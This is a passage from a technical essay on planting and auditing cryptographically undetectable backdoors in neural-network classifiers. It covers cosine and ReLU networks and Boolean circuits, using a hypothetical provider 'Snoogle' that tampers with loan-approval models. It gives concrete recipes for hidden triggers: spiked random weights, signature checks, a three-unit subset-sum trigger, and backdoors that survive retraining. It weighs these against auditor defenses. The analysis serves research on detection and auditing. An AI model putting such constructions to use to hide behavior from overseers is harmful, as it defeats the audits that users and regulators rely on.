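### Honest training with dishonest random numbers

A bank that audits only the linear layer's weights can bound the score but can't tell whether any input reaches the bound. Each feature lies between −1 and 1, so the score can't exceed |w₁| + … + |w_m|. Reaching this limit would take an input that makes every cosine 1 or −1 at once, matching the sign of its weight. The weights themselves aren't suspicious either, since honest training produced them.

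The bank could also supply the training data and demand a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm on that data. Snoogle could provide a valid proof and still deliver a backdoored network, unless the proof also covered the source of the random numbers.

Keeping the trained part simple is therefore not enough to make a model auditable. In the example, the first layer contains 200 million numbers that are supposed to look random, which leaves plenty of room to hide a pattern. A learner can recover a close copy of the network from examples if the directions are fixed in advance, because the network is then a linear classifier over known features. But when the learner also has to find the directions, the hardness of CLWE makes even networks with a single periodic unit difficult to learn, as *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition* notes.

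The most direct remedy is for the bank to control the randomness. It could choose a short random seed and require Snoogle to compute the directions from it with a public generator. The bank could then compute the same directions and compare every entry. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest having several servers generate the random numbers jointly, which works as long as at least one is honest.

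This still leaves the rest of the training unchecked. Vafa and colleagues describe a fuller version, in which an honest party supplies the random numbers and the provider returns a short proof that it trained the model correctly. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. This version is better suited to a customer who only needs computing power than to one who relies on the provider to decide how to train the model. It also can't rule out poisoned training data if the provider chooses the data.

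In most neural networks, unlike this one, training also adjusts the first layer, which could destroy the backdoor. Suppose further training moved each direction in the example randomly by 2% of its length. The products gᵢ·k would then typically move by 0.4, and the key would on average reverse only about 4% of each feature. Real training doesn't move weights at random, so this only roughly indicates how delicate the pattern is. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor can be made to survive further training.

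### What the key is worth

The definition of undetectability requires the honest model to be random. If the honest procedure always produced the same directions, the bank could check for them. The theorem therefore does not cover a network whose first layer is a fixed published design.

A second weakness is that the key is the same for every input. If the bank obtains both the original and altered versions of a customer's application, it can subtract one from the other to get k. It can then prove the sabotage by computing gᵢ·k for every direction. Only about 2% of these products would be within 0.01 of a half-integer in an honest network, compared with nearly all of them in Snoogle's. A customer with both versions could also extract the key and resell it.

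Signature-based backdoors avoid this problem by giving each input its own trigger, but an auditor who reads the model can find the code that checks the signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a natural training procedure can have a backdoor that is both undetectable to such an auditor and impossible to copy from examples.

The most damaging objection is that the key may give Snoogle little power that others lack. Bogdanov and colleagues report that someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial changes than its holder can, and they credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. They don't describe the attack, but the kernel suggests how it could work. Moving an input a distance of 1 in a random direction reduces its similarity to the original to about three parts in a billion. The new score is then practically unrelated to the old one and about as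 likely to be positive as negative. An outsider who can query the network should therefore need only a few attempts to reverse a decision, using a change one-twentieth the length of Snoogle's key.

This undercuts the 2022 paper's claim that the backdoor needs much smaller changes than naturally occurring adversarial examples do. The paper bases the comparison on a general result that most random inputs lie within about √n of a decision boundary. But that is an upper limit, and a particular network's boundary can be much closer. The theorem also implies that no efficient auditor can distinguish a robust network from one in which every input has a nearby adversarial example. This matters much less if honest networks of this type aren't robust.

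The key still has some advantages for Snoogle. It works on practically every input, and a customer can apply it without querying the network. Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction gives the holder a provable advantage over efficient outsiders, and this advantage grows exponentially with the ratio of inputs to first-layer outputs. However, it makes distant inputs produce nearly the same output instead of reversing a decision. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a similar variant for cosine features. If gᵢ·k is close to a whole number instead of a half-integer, adding k leaves every cosine almost unchanged, so two very different applications get nearly the same score.

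The size of the key is also a practical problem. The key has length 2√d, so it changes each of the d input values by about 2 on average, however large d is. If these are pixel values between 0 and 1, most of the altered values will be outside that range. Rescaling the inputs doesn't solve this, because the network generalizes well only if similar inputs are within about half a unit of each other, and the key is always at least four times that length.

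A bank might therefore catch triggers at run time even though it can't detect the backdoor in the network. CryptoAILab's *CryptoBackdoor*, the code for a 2026 paper on how stealthy these backdoors are in practice, includes a detector that flags any input whose largest entry exceeds a threshold. Averaging the network's outputs over noisy copies of the input might also defend against triggers, but only if the noise is large compared with the key.

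Collins and colleagues built the backdoor with standard scientific software, which shows that planting it takes no specialized cryptographic software. They found no detectable difference from clean networks in either weights or outputs, but statistical tests like theirs can rule out only the detection methods that were tried. They also did not examine the hardness of the underlying lattice problem.

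### The lattice assumption in December 2026

The structured-lattice algorithm that Anthropic published in November 2026 doesn't affect this theorem, which requires lattice problems to be hard only in the worst case. According to CIRG, the algorithm applies to module lattices and solves some versions of LWE built on them. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, which is only slightly faster growth than a polynomial. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, concludes that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography.

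CLWE also gives such an algorithm no obvious structure to exploit, because its vectors and secret are random and have no algebraic pattern. CIRG considers the lack of a better attack on unstructured systems meaningful evidence that the mainstream ones are secure. It expects the module-lattice attack to improve soon, but an improved attack would threaten the backdoor only if it no longer needed the extra structure of module lattices.

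Another result from 2026 would directly affect the theorem if correct. *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) presents an algorithm that, combined with known reductions, would solve both LWE and the approximate shortest-vector problem on general lattices. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry responded with a theorem that appears to rule out the approach, and said they knew of no repair that meaningfully gets around their theorem. Simon's October revision addresses their objection, which they had not withdrawn as of October 11. For now, then, the algorithm is not a good reason to give up the assumption.

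Even a correct version would help only auditors with a large quantum computer. It would make the 2022 theorem's assumption, which concerns quantum algorithms, false. But the later reduction from LWE would still protect the backdoor from auditors with ordinary computers, as long as lattice problems remain hard for those computers.

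## ReLU networks with one hidden layer

Most neural networks use the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t) instead of a cosine. A ReLU unit outputs zero until the weighted sum of its inputs passes a certain level, and from there its output rises in a straight line. A network with one hidden layer of m such units computes

f(x) = a₁ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_mReLU(w_m·x + b_m).

The network's width, m, is its number of hidden units. An auditor can learn far more from the weights of such a network than from random examples of its behavior. But even with the weights, it is still hard to distinguish random weights that have been tampered with from ones that have not, and to find the input with the highest score.

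### A slight stretch in a secret direction

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a backdoor for a very simple network of this kind. Each weight vector consists of d random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and there are no constants bᵢ. The network averages the outputs of its units and approves an application if the average exceeds a threshold, which is the only parameter that training sets.

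Snoogle again tampers only with the random numbers. It picks a secret vector v of length 1 that involves just k of the d inputs, then draws weight vectors that vary slightly more along v than in other directions, with variance 1 + θ instead of 1. Statisticians call θ the spike. A customer whose application is a vector of length 1 adds λv to it, where λ is greater than 1/θ. The units then receive more extreme sums. ReLU replaces the negative sums with zero and keeps the positive ones, so the average output rises and the network approves, but adding λv can't turn an approval into a refusal.

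### How faint the spike must be

An auditor looking for the spike faces the detection problem of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), a method for finding a direction that involves few variables but along which the data vary unusually. The auditor receives m vectors of d numbers each and must decide whether they come from the standard normal distribution or from the version with a spike along some unknown v.

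Suppose d and m are both 10,000, v involves 20 inputs equally, and θ = 0.5. Anyone who knows v can compute wᵢ·v for every unit. The variance of these products will be about 1.5 instead of 1, while chance would typically shift it by only 0.014. An auditor without v could compare the inputs one at a time, but the variance of the weights on each of the 20 inputs rises only from 1 to 1.025. In an honest network, almost 400 of the 10,000 inputs would exceed 1.025 by chance.

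The size of the spike determines what an auditor can achieve. For this example the boundaries are, up to constant factors:

| Spike θ | Auditor with unlimited time | Known fast methods |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.14 | Fails | Fail |
| About 0.14 to 0.6 | Succeeds | Fail |
| Above about 0.6 | Succeeds | Succeed |

*Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019) gives the lower boundary as √(k log d/m). An auditor can get close to this boundary by checking every set of 20 inputs for a direction with too much variance, but there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ such sets. According to *Sparse PCA via Covariance Thresholding* (2013), a simple method that compares the variances of single inputs needs k² log d samples, which puts the upper boundary at k√(log d/m).

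The constants matter at this size. In an honest network, the largest of the 10,000 variances would be about 1.06, so comparing variances reliably reveals only spikes of about 1.2 or more, twice the nominal boundary. The guarantee for the exhaustive test in *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure* (2018) is even looser, with a cutoff about 1.3 above the normal variance for a 1% chance of error. These proofs therefore don't establish a gap between slow and fast auditors at d = 10,000, though they do for much larger networks.

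Logarithmic factors add to the uncertainty. Brennan and Bresler's hardness theorem omits them and puts the boundary for fast methods at √(k²/m), which is 0.2 here. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) assume that detection is hard up to the order of 0.6.

### The planted clique assumption

The belief that no fast method works in the middle range comes from the planted clique problem. In a graph of n points, each pair is connected with probability ½. Then k of the points are chosen and all connected to one another, forming a clique. The problem is to find this clique, or just to tell whether one was added. Chance produces cliques of up to about 2 log₂ n points, so an exhaustive search can detect a larger one, but all known polynomial-time methods need a clique on the order of √n points.

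*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) lowers the constant in front of √n but not the order itself. One of its algorithms finds cliques of about 0.33√n points in roughly n^2.37 steps, and slower ones find smaller fractions of √n. With 10,000 points, 0.33√n is 33, hardly more than the 27 or so that could arise by chance, so the assumed gap again concerns very large problems.

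Brennan and Bresler showed how to turn a graph with a planted clique into data with a sparse spike, so a fast detector for spikes would also detect cliques. Their result implies that if k is small enough compared with m and d, sparse PCA stays hard even if someone finds fast algorithms for cliques much smaller than √n, as long as cliques whose size is some smaller power of n remain hard to detect.

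This backdoor has a weaker security guarantee than the one for cosine networks. Cryptographers have derived the hardness of lattice problems from worst-case problems, but nobody has done so for finding planted cliques. Anyone can also find a planted clique in n^O(log n) steps by exhaustive search, so the assumption can't guarantee security against an auditor who has that much time. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the auditor's advantage tends to zero, but not as fast as cryptographers require.

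The theorem also needs a correction, because Goldwasser and colleagues allow θ to be a constant, and a constant spike becomes easy to detect in large networks if k is well below √d. With d and m both 100 million and k = 251, a spike of θ = 1 raises the variance of 251 inputs by 0.004 each. Chance deviations are about 0.00014, so comparing variances would reveal the spike. To hide it, Snoogle must keep θ below about 0.1, and the condition λ > 1/θ then makes the key more than ten times as long as the application.

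### What the ReLU key is worth

A key this long would work without any tampering. In a wide honest network, the average output on an input x is close to |x|/√(2π), where |x| is the length of x. Applications of length 1 therefore score about 0.40, with a typical spread of 0.006 when m = 10,000, and a useful threshold has to lie within that narrow band. Suppose θ = 0.5 and the key has length 2.5. Adding the key to an application raises the score to about 1.29 in Snoogle's network. In an honest network, adding any vector of length 2.5 at right angles to the application raises the score to about 1.07, which is also far above the threshold.

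Someone who can see the weights can raise the score by about 0.025, four times the typical spread, by moving the application 0.05 in the direction of the average weight vector. That move is a fiftieth of the length of Snoogle's key. The theorem shows that an auditor can't detect the tampering, but the tampering gives Snoogle almost nothing that others lack.

Goldwasser and colleagues say that the argument extends to averages with unequal weights, as long as no small group of units dominates. The output weights must still be nonnegative, because if training produces positive and negative weights that cancel, the extra output along v cancels too.

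### Pretrained image classifiers

In 2026 Choudhary and colleagues claimed that their backdoor for pretrained image classifiers is provably undetectable, and Eggen and colleagues conjectured that theirs is also undetectable.

Random networks come with a population of models without backdoors for comparison, but a pretrained classifier is a single set of weights. Choudhary and colleagues create a population by adding random noise to the pretrained weights. Assuming that sparse PCA is hard, they prove that no efficient auditor can tell their backdoored model from a noisy one. They argue that this is the right comparison because a fair auditor should accept the noisy models, which give the same answers as the original if no input is too close to its decision boundary.

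Eggen and colleagues object that such noisy weights don't occur naturally. An auditor could reject every model with added noise, and this would hurt only those honest suppliers who add noise for no reason. The theorem doesn't address whether an auditor can recognize the noise in trained weights. If the original weights are public, the auditor can also compare the supplied weights with them.

The experiments raise another difficulty, because the backdoored classifiers lost between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points of accuracy. On 10,000 labeled images, chance would shift a classifier's measured accuracy by less than half a point, so an accuracy test would often separate the backdoored models from the noisy ones if the noisy ones give the same answers as the original. If the noisy models lose as much accuracy as the backdoored ones, they don't give the same answers, and the argument for treating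 them as clean fails. The three published detectors that Choudhary and colleagues tried did poorly, with an average advantage of 0.12, but this is little evidence of how well an auditor who knows what to look for would do.

Eggen and colleagues report, perhaps more importantly, that trained networks already contain internal directions that an attacker can exploit. An attacker may therefore only have to find one and strengthen it, in which case an honestly trained network has much the same weakness.

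### Which networks a learner can copy

Relearning works as a defense only for classes that a learner can copy from examples. For networks with one hidden layer, whether a learner can do this depends on the width, the signs of the output weights aᵢ and the noise in the examples. The following results assume standard normal inputs.

If the width is fixed, learning takes polynomial time. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) recount in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* that a 2023 algorithm was the first to achieve this for output weights of both signs without assumptions about the hidden weight vectors. Later work reduced the running time to (dm/ε)^O(m), where d is the number of inputs, m is the number of hidden units and ε is the permitted error. The width is still in the exponent, so with 100 inputs, ε = 0.1 and the constant in the exponent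 taken as 1, learning takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ steps for three units and 10⁴⁰ for ten.

Two papers from October 2026 removed the width from the exponent for networks whose output weights are all positive. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that if there are no constants bᵢ and the labels are exact, an algorithm can learn the network in time polynomial in d, m and 1/ε. With probability at least 2/3, its root-mean-square error is at most ε times the root-mean-square size of the network's output. The result requires no assumptions about how the weight vectors relate to one another, and a variant of the algorithm works when the labels contain independent noise.

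The algorithm starts from the identity ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2. The learner estimates the linear part of the network from the examples and subtracts it, which leaves a sum of absolute values |wᵢ·x|. It then picks a random probe direction u and estimates a matrix in which each unit's contribution is proportional to |wᵢ·u| raised to a high power. At the 20th power, for example, a unit whose weight vector is twice as well aligned with u as the others contributes about a million times as much as each of them, so the matrix essentially gives that unit's direction. Repeating this with many probes gives rough directions for all the important units, and further rounds refine them.

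Positive weights matter because the contributions can't cancel. With mixed signs, two units could hide each other in the matrix.

Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, proves a similar theorem for networks without constants whose output weights are nonnegative and add up to at most 1. The labels may be noisy as long as their average at each input is correct and the noise has bounded variance. The copy has squared error ε, is also a positive network, and has at most twice as many units as the original. A second theorem allows arbitrary labels with a bounded second moment. The squared error exceeds the unavoidable noise by at most ε plus a multiple of the squared distance between the average labels and the nearest positive network. That multiple grows roughly as m³.

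With mixed signs, learning becomes as hard as a lattice problem. In *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) consider networks with constants bᵢ and a width that grows faster than √(d log d). The labels contain Gaussian noise whose standard deviation can be as small as one over any fixed polynomial in d. If a polynomial-time learner could improve on always guessing the average label by at least one over some polynomial in d, then a quantum computer could, in polynomial time, approximate the length of the shortest nonzero vector in any lattice to within a polynomial factor.

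The hard networks compute a rapidly repeating zigzag wave along one secret direction w. Li and colleagues turn Continuous Learning With Errors, the lattice-based problem behind the cosine backdoor, into the problem of learning this wave. The network needs one ReLU unit per corner, and each period has two corners. With 10,000 inputs, the proof requires at least 200 periods per unit of distance, and w·x almost always lies between −5 and 5, so the network needs about 4,000 units. The output weights must alternate in sign to make the wave go up and down. A network with only positive output weights can't compute a zigzag because its graph can only bend upward.

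Diakonikolas and colleagues note that it remains open whether a learner can copy mixed-sign networks without constants in fully polynomial time.

### What the weights give away

A network that nobody can learn from examples may still be easy to audit, because the auditor can read the weights directly. In the zigzag network, all 4,000 weight vectors point along the same secret line, w. An auditor sees this at once, plots the score against w·x, and checks the 4,000 corners for the highest and lowest values. This is no harder than auditing a single curve in an additive model.

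Snoogle also has little room to disguise a network with one hidden layer when the inputs are real numbers. Each unit bends the function along the boundary where its weighted sum crosses zero. Two units can cancel each other's bend only if they share that boundary, and an auditor can find such units by comparing their weights. Merging them leaves a standard list of bends, which is the same for any two networks that give the same score on every real input. An auditor with a trusted network could therefore quickly check whether a suspect one always agrees with it. If it doesn't, the auditor can use any bend that appears on only one list to find inputs on which the scores differ.

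Even black-box access can be enough to get such a list. *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (Liu, 2025) gives an algorithm that chooses its own inputs and recovers any sum of functions that each depend on one direction. The functions may have any shape of limited steepness, but no two directions may be nearly parallel. The outputs the algorithm receives must also be accurate to within one over a polynomial in the size of the problem. The Fourier transform of each function lies along a single line, and the algorithm searches for these lines much as Goldreich–Levin searches for large coefficients.

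Liu's copy is accurate at every point in a chosen ball, so it also reproduces any hidden behavior there and can't serve as the clean copy in the relearning defense. Its only benefit is that it lets an auditor with black-box access do roughly what an auditor with the weights can do.

### A trigger behind three units

Seeing the suspicious part of a network doesn't always reveal its trigger. Suppose the inputs are yes/no answers, coded as 1 and 0, and let S = c₁x₁ + … + c_nx_n, where the cᵢ are whole numbers. Snoogle picks a target T and adds three units to the network:

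ReLU(S − T + 1) − 2ReLU(S − T) + ReLU(S − T − 1).

If S = T, the units output 1, 0 and 0, and the total is 1. For any other whole number S, the total is 0. Below T, all three units output 0, and above T, their weighted outputs cancel. If S is 5 above T, for example, the total is 6 − 10 + 4 = 0. With numbers 14, 23, 31 and 47 and a target of 61, the only trigger is yes to the first and last questions and no to the others. Snoogle multiplies the total by 100 and adds it to the loan score, which forces an approval on the trigger and leaves all other scores unchanged.

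An auditor who reads the weights will notice three units with identical, unusually large weights and constants that differ by 1. But to find the trigger, the auditor must again solve the subset-sum problem. Three ReLU units also let Snoogle make an isolated change of any size, which a linear model does not.

With 200 answers and 60-digit numbers, the best known algorithms would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps. In late October 2026, these algorithms still needed roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The auditor may not even be able to tell whether a trigger exists, since T could be a total that no combination reaches. Run-time detection and mitigation, however, are trivial, because the auditor can flag any application for which the three units add up to 1, or delete the units.

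Numbers that long are too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, which represents whole numbers exactly only up to about 9 × 10¹⁵. If all the sums stay below that limit, the search becomes easy because many combinations share each total. The auditor can fix all but 60 of the answers, split those 60 into two halves, list the roughly one billion partial sums of each half, and look for a pair, one from each half, that brings the total to the target. This will probably find a trigger, though not necessarily the one Snoogle chose.

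The example also depends on the inputs being whole numbers. If the answers can be any numbers between 0 and 1, an auditor can easily adjust them until S = T. A network with m units and real inputs has at most 2ᵐ combinations of active and inactive units. The score is linear within each combination, so linear programming can find its maximum there. Twenty units require at most about a million linear programs, however many inputs there are. Networks of fixed width with real inputs are therefore easy to search as well as learnable.

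### Finding the worst input is NP-hard

For wider networks, the search is NP-hard even with real inputs and tiny weights. A short proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem also used to show that tree ensembles are hard to search. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause becomes one unit. The clause "x₀ or not x₁ or x₂" becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₀ − x₂), which equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.

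Intermediate values such as ½ would allow an input to satisfy contradictory clauses. To prevent this, the network adds ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) for each variable, which is the distance from xᵢ to the nearest whole number. Its score is ½ minus the sum of these distances and the clause units. If some assignment makes every clause true, the highest score is ½. If not, rounding any input to whole numbers leaves at least one clause false. That clause's unit and the distances of its three variables add up to at least 1, so no score exceeds −½. Deciding whether the network ever approves anybody therefore solves 3-SAT. A formula with 100 variables and 420 clauses needs only 620 units, and no weight is larger than 2.

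Networks with positive output weights are learnable but also hard to search. Suppose each person in a group is an input between −1 and 1, and every friendship between two people u and v adds |x_u − x_v| to the score, which takes two ReLU units with output weights of 1. The score is highest when the inputs split the people into two sets with as many friendships as possible between them. Finding that split is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. The lowest score is easy to find with linear programming, because a network with positive output weights is convex. An auditor can therefore quickly rule out a trigger that lowers the score too far, but not one that raises it too far.

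NP-hardness has guaranteed slightly less since October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables n. The new algorithm runs in time 2 to the power of n log log n/√(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. If that constant is 1, the exponent is only about 3% smaller than n even at a million variables. According to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the algorithm gives nothing new for subset sum, and whether NP-hard problems have polynomial-time algorithms was still open on December 3, 2026.

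If the network has few inputs, an exact search is possible at any width. With three inputs, the boundaries of 1,000 units divide the space into at most about 167 million regions, and the score is linear in each. But the number of regions grows roughly as mᵈ for m units and d inputs, so exact search doesn't help with a typical loan model, which has hundreds of inputs.

The 3-SAT network is hard to hide inside a useful model because its score is usually far below zero. Random yes/no answers violate about an eighth of the clauses, so with 420 clauses the score is usually around −50. If Snoogle added this to a useful loan score, the network would refuse nearly every applicant. Snoogle would first have to replace negative values with zero, which takes another ReLU unit that reads the outputs of the first ones, and therefore a second hidden layer.

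## Boolean circuits of growing depth, and transformers

Networks with more hidden layers can perform more elaborate checks, and a deep enough network can carry out any cryptographic procedure. Complexity theorists use Boolean circuits to study what added depth makes possible. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, simple units that each read bits and output a single bit. Theorists classify circuits by the kinds of gate they use and by depth, the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

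| Class | Gates | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT; AND and OR gates take any number of inputs | Constant |
| AC0[2] | The same, plus parity gates, which output 1 if an odd number of their inputs are 1 | Constant |
| TC0 | Threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set level | Constant |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT; AND and OR gates take two inputs | Proportional to log n |
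| Polynomial-size circuits | The same as NC1 | Any |

These definitions describe how circuits grow with the number of inputs n. In every class, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with n, and "constant" depth doesn't depend on n. Each class contains the ones above it. A threshold gate is a linear classifier, so a neural network with a fixed number of layers is a TC0 circuit if its units output only 0 or 1. TC0 circuits can take a majority vote among n bits, which AC0[2] circuits can't. According to Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, it was an open question in May 2026 whether NC1 circuits can compute anything that TC0 circuits can't.

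### A signature check beside the model

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) describe a backdoor that Snoogle can attach to any classifier. The backdoor divides the input into a single bit y, a block σ long enough to hold a digital signature, and the remainder w. The original model runs as usual while a second circuit checks whether σ is a valid signature of w and y under Snoogle's public key. If the signature is valid, the output is y; otherwise, it is the original model's answer.

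A customer who wants an approval sets y to "approve" and gets a matching signature from Snoogle. Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, produces 512-bit signatures, so the customer would change at most 513 bits. A loan form hardly has room for these bits, but a photograph can hold them in the least significant bits of its pixels.

The public key is part of the model, but an auditor would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing other people's triggers doesn't help. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this by noting that the auditor can replace Snoogle's public key with one from their own key pair and sign as many examples as they like. If Snoogle's triggers helped the auditor find new adversarial inputs, the auditor's own signed examples would help just as much.

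The backdoor also tends to survive further training. Gradient descent changes a weight only if changing it slightly would affect the network's output on the training examples. None of the bank's examples contains a valid signature, so the last unit of the check stays off and gradient descent doesn't update the weights behind it. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make any network of threshold units immune to gradient descent by running three copies and taking a majority vote. This is a modest result, because a threshold unit's output jumps instead of rising gradually, so gradient descent hardly works on such networks anyway.

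Checking a signature normally takes a long sequence of steps, but Snoogle can avoid needing a deep circuit by computing those steps in advance. It extends the signature with a record of every intermediate result in the verification, much like the extra fields that let tree ensembles hide a hash check. The circuit only has to confirm that each recorded result follows from the few before it. It can run these checks in parallel and combine them with one large AND gate, so the depth is constant for any signature scheme. However, if verification takes a million steps, the input needs room for about a million extra bits.

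One signature scheme based on lattices needs no such record. A message m and a signature σ, both rows of bits, must satisfy a list of equations m·Aᵢ·σ = yᵢ (mod q), where the matrices Aᵢ and the numbers yᵢ are part of the public key. Goldwasser and colleagues check this in four layers:

1. Multiply every bit of the message by every bit of the signature.
2. For each equation, combine these products into the left side minus the right, and take the sine of π/q times the result. The sine is near zero only if the two sides agree, or nearly agree, modulo q.
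3. Test whether each sine is small enough.
4. Take the AND of all the tests.

If the original network already has at least four layers, the backdoor doesn't make it deeper. The check accepts near misses, but even these are hard to forge if lattice problems are hard in the worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues think such layers would look fairly natural in a trained network, but they haven't proved that an auditor couldn't recognize them.

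### How much depth pseudorandom functions need

Relearning fails as a defense for any class that can express pseudorandom functions.

AC0 circuits can't compute pseudorandom functions. The theorem of Linial, Mansour and Nisan shows that nearly all of an AC0 circuit's Fourier weight is on small sets of input bits. For any Boolean function, flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output with probability equal to the average set size, weighted by Fourier weight, divided by the number of input bits. This probability is about ½ for a random function but close to zero for an AC0 circuit with many input bits, so a few dozen pairs of queries are enough to tell the two apart.

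Parity gates defeat this test, because flipping any one of their inputs changes their output. But in 1987 Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky proved that AC0[2] circuits can't compute certain simple functions, and their proofs contain a stronger test, an efficient algorithm that can tell an AC0[2] circuit from a random function given the function's complete truth table. Razborov and Steven Rudich later called proofs with this property "natural". As Karchmer (2023) explains in *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs*, a natural proof against a class rules out pseudorandom functions in that class. An observer can avoid writing out all 2ⁿ rows of the table by fixing most of the inputs and writing out the table for the rest, which can number as few as a power of log n.

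This attack takes quasi-polynomial time, as does a learning algorithm for AC0[2] that Carmosino and colleagues derived from the same proofs in 2016. The learning algorithm works for uniform inputs if the learner can choose its queries, according to Oliveira and Santhanam (2016) in *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness*. Quasi-polynomial time can still be far too long in practice, since n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰ for 1,000 inputs. Because of these algorithms, AC0[2] can't contain pseudorandom functions that withstand quasi-polynomial attacks, but it may contain weaker ones that withstand only polynomial-time attacks. Ball and colleagues proposed the first candidate for such a weaker function in 2026, according to Ding, Jain and Komargodski (2026) in *Pseudorandom Functions in NC1 from LWE/LPN/CDH*.

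A class without pseudorandom functions can still be hard to learn. Karchmer gives the example of circuits that take a majority vote among linear classifiers. A natural proof by Noam Nisan shows that these circuits can't express pseudorandom functions. Yet if certain lattice problems are hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these circuits from random examples for every distribution of inputs.

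Moni Naor and Omer Reingold showed in 1997 that circuits with a few more layers of threshold gates can compute pseudorandom functions. The secret key in their construction is a list of numbers a₀, a₁, …, aₙ. On an input x, the function multiplies a₀ by every aᵢ for which xᵢ = 1, then raises a fixed number g to that product modulo a large prime. Threshold circuits can multiply a long list of numbers in constant depth, so with some stored powers of g the whole calculation is in TC0. The function is secure if no efficient observer who knows gᵃ and gᵇ can tell gᵃᵇ from a random power of g. Another version relies on the difficulty of factoring, and a large quantum computer could break both.

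Oliveira and Santhanam note that, under assumptions of this kind, no algorithm can learn TC0 circuits even in sub-exponential time. They also prove that a typical class either contains pseudorandom functions that withstand sub-exponential attacks or is learnable in sub-exponential time, but not both. In this result, the attacker and the learner can each be a different circuit for each input size, instead of a single algorithm.

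NC1 includes TC0, so it also contains Naor and Reingold's functions. In August 2026, Ding and colleagues added constructions from three more basic assumptions. The first is that ordinary learning with errors (LWE), the lattice problem from earlier sections, is hard. The second is that learning parity with noise is hard. In that problem, the solver must recover a secret parity function from answers that are sometimes wrong. The third is that nobody can efficiently compute gᵃᵇ from gᵃ and gᵇ, which is weaker than Naor and Reingold's assumption. Earlier NC1 constructions from lattices relied on a version of LWE with extra algebraic structure, and the quantum algorithm published in November 2026 exploits structure of this kind.

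The new constructions modify a 1986 design by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, which evaluates a function by walking down a tree. A generator expands a secret seed into two new seeds, the first input bit selects one, the generator expands that one, and so on. Sixty input bits require 60 runs of the generator, one after another, so the circuit is very deep. Ding and colleagues use far fewer levels with many branches each, and shorten the seed to the square root of its length at each level. The generator's depth is proportional to the logarithm of the seed length, so it halves at each level. Seeds of 65,536, 256 and 16 bits, for example, give depths in the ratio 16 to 8 to 4. The total is always less than twice the depth of the first level. The last seeds are too short to be secure by themselves, so for these levels the proof switches to a statistical argument that holds however much computation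 the attacker can do.

### An unfindable trigger in two layers

A model class can contain triggers that nobody can find even if it contains no pseudorandom functions. Benny Applebaum, Yuval Ishai and Eyal Kushilevitz proved in 2004 that if NC1 contains a one-way function, there is also a one-way function in which each output bit depends on only four input bits.

Snoogle can pick a random input x*, compute F(x*), and build a check for whether F(x) = F(x*). Each output bit gives a condition on four input bits, which Snoogle can write as at most 15 clauses, each excluding one combination of the four bits that produces the wrong value. If F has 1,000 output bits, the check is an AND of at most 15,000 clauses, each an OR of four inputs, some of them negated. This formula has only two layers, yet anyone who finds an input that satisfies it has inverted F. Random tests will almost never satisfy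 it, because otherwise guessing would invert F.

If the honest model is also an AND of clauses, Snoogle can combine it with the check without adding a layer. Suppose the honest model has 100 clauses and approves an applicant if they all hold. The altered model should approve if all 100 hold or if all 15,000 clauses of the check hold. This is equivalent to pairing every honest clause with every clause of the check and requiring at least one clause in each pair to hold. The result is again an AND of ORs, with 1.5 million clauses.

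An auditor may not be able to tell whether a trigger exists. Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz also constructed pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. A generator's output is longer than its input, so most strings of that length aren't the output for any input. If Snoogle draws the check's target at random, the check probably never succeeds, but no efficient auditor can distinguish that target from one computed from a real x*. The auditor could still object to the check, because an honest supplier would have no reason to include one.

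Run-time detection, however, is feasible for these formulas. If the honest model's clauses have at most four inputs each, the auditor can relearn the model much like the lender's rule in the section on decision trees. The learner starts with every possible clause of up to four inputs, about 64 million clauses for 100 inputs, and deletes each one that some approved application violates. This takes polynomial time and works for any distribution of inputs, so the auditor can flag x* when it arrives.

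### Proofs without assumptions

Researchers don't need cryptographic assumptions if the auditor is weak enough. In September 2026, Chattopadhyay, Hatami and colleagues constructed keyed functions that no AC0[2] auditor can distinguish from random ones (*Exponential Correlation Bounds for Polynomials*). The auditor is itself a constant-depth circuit, but it can choose each query to the function based on earlier answers.

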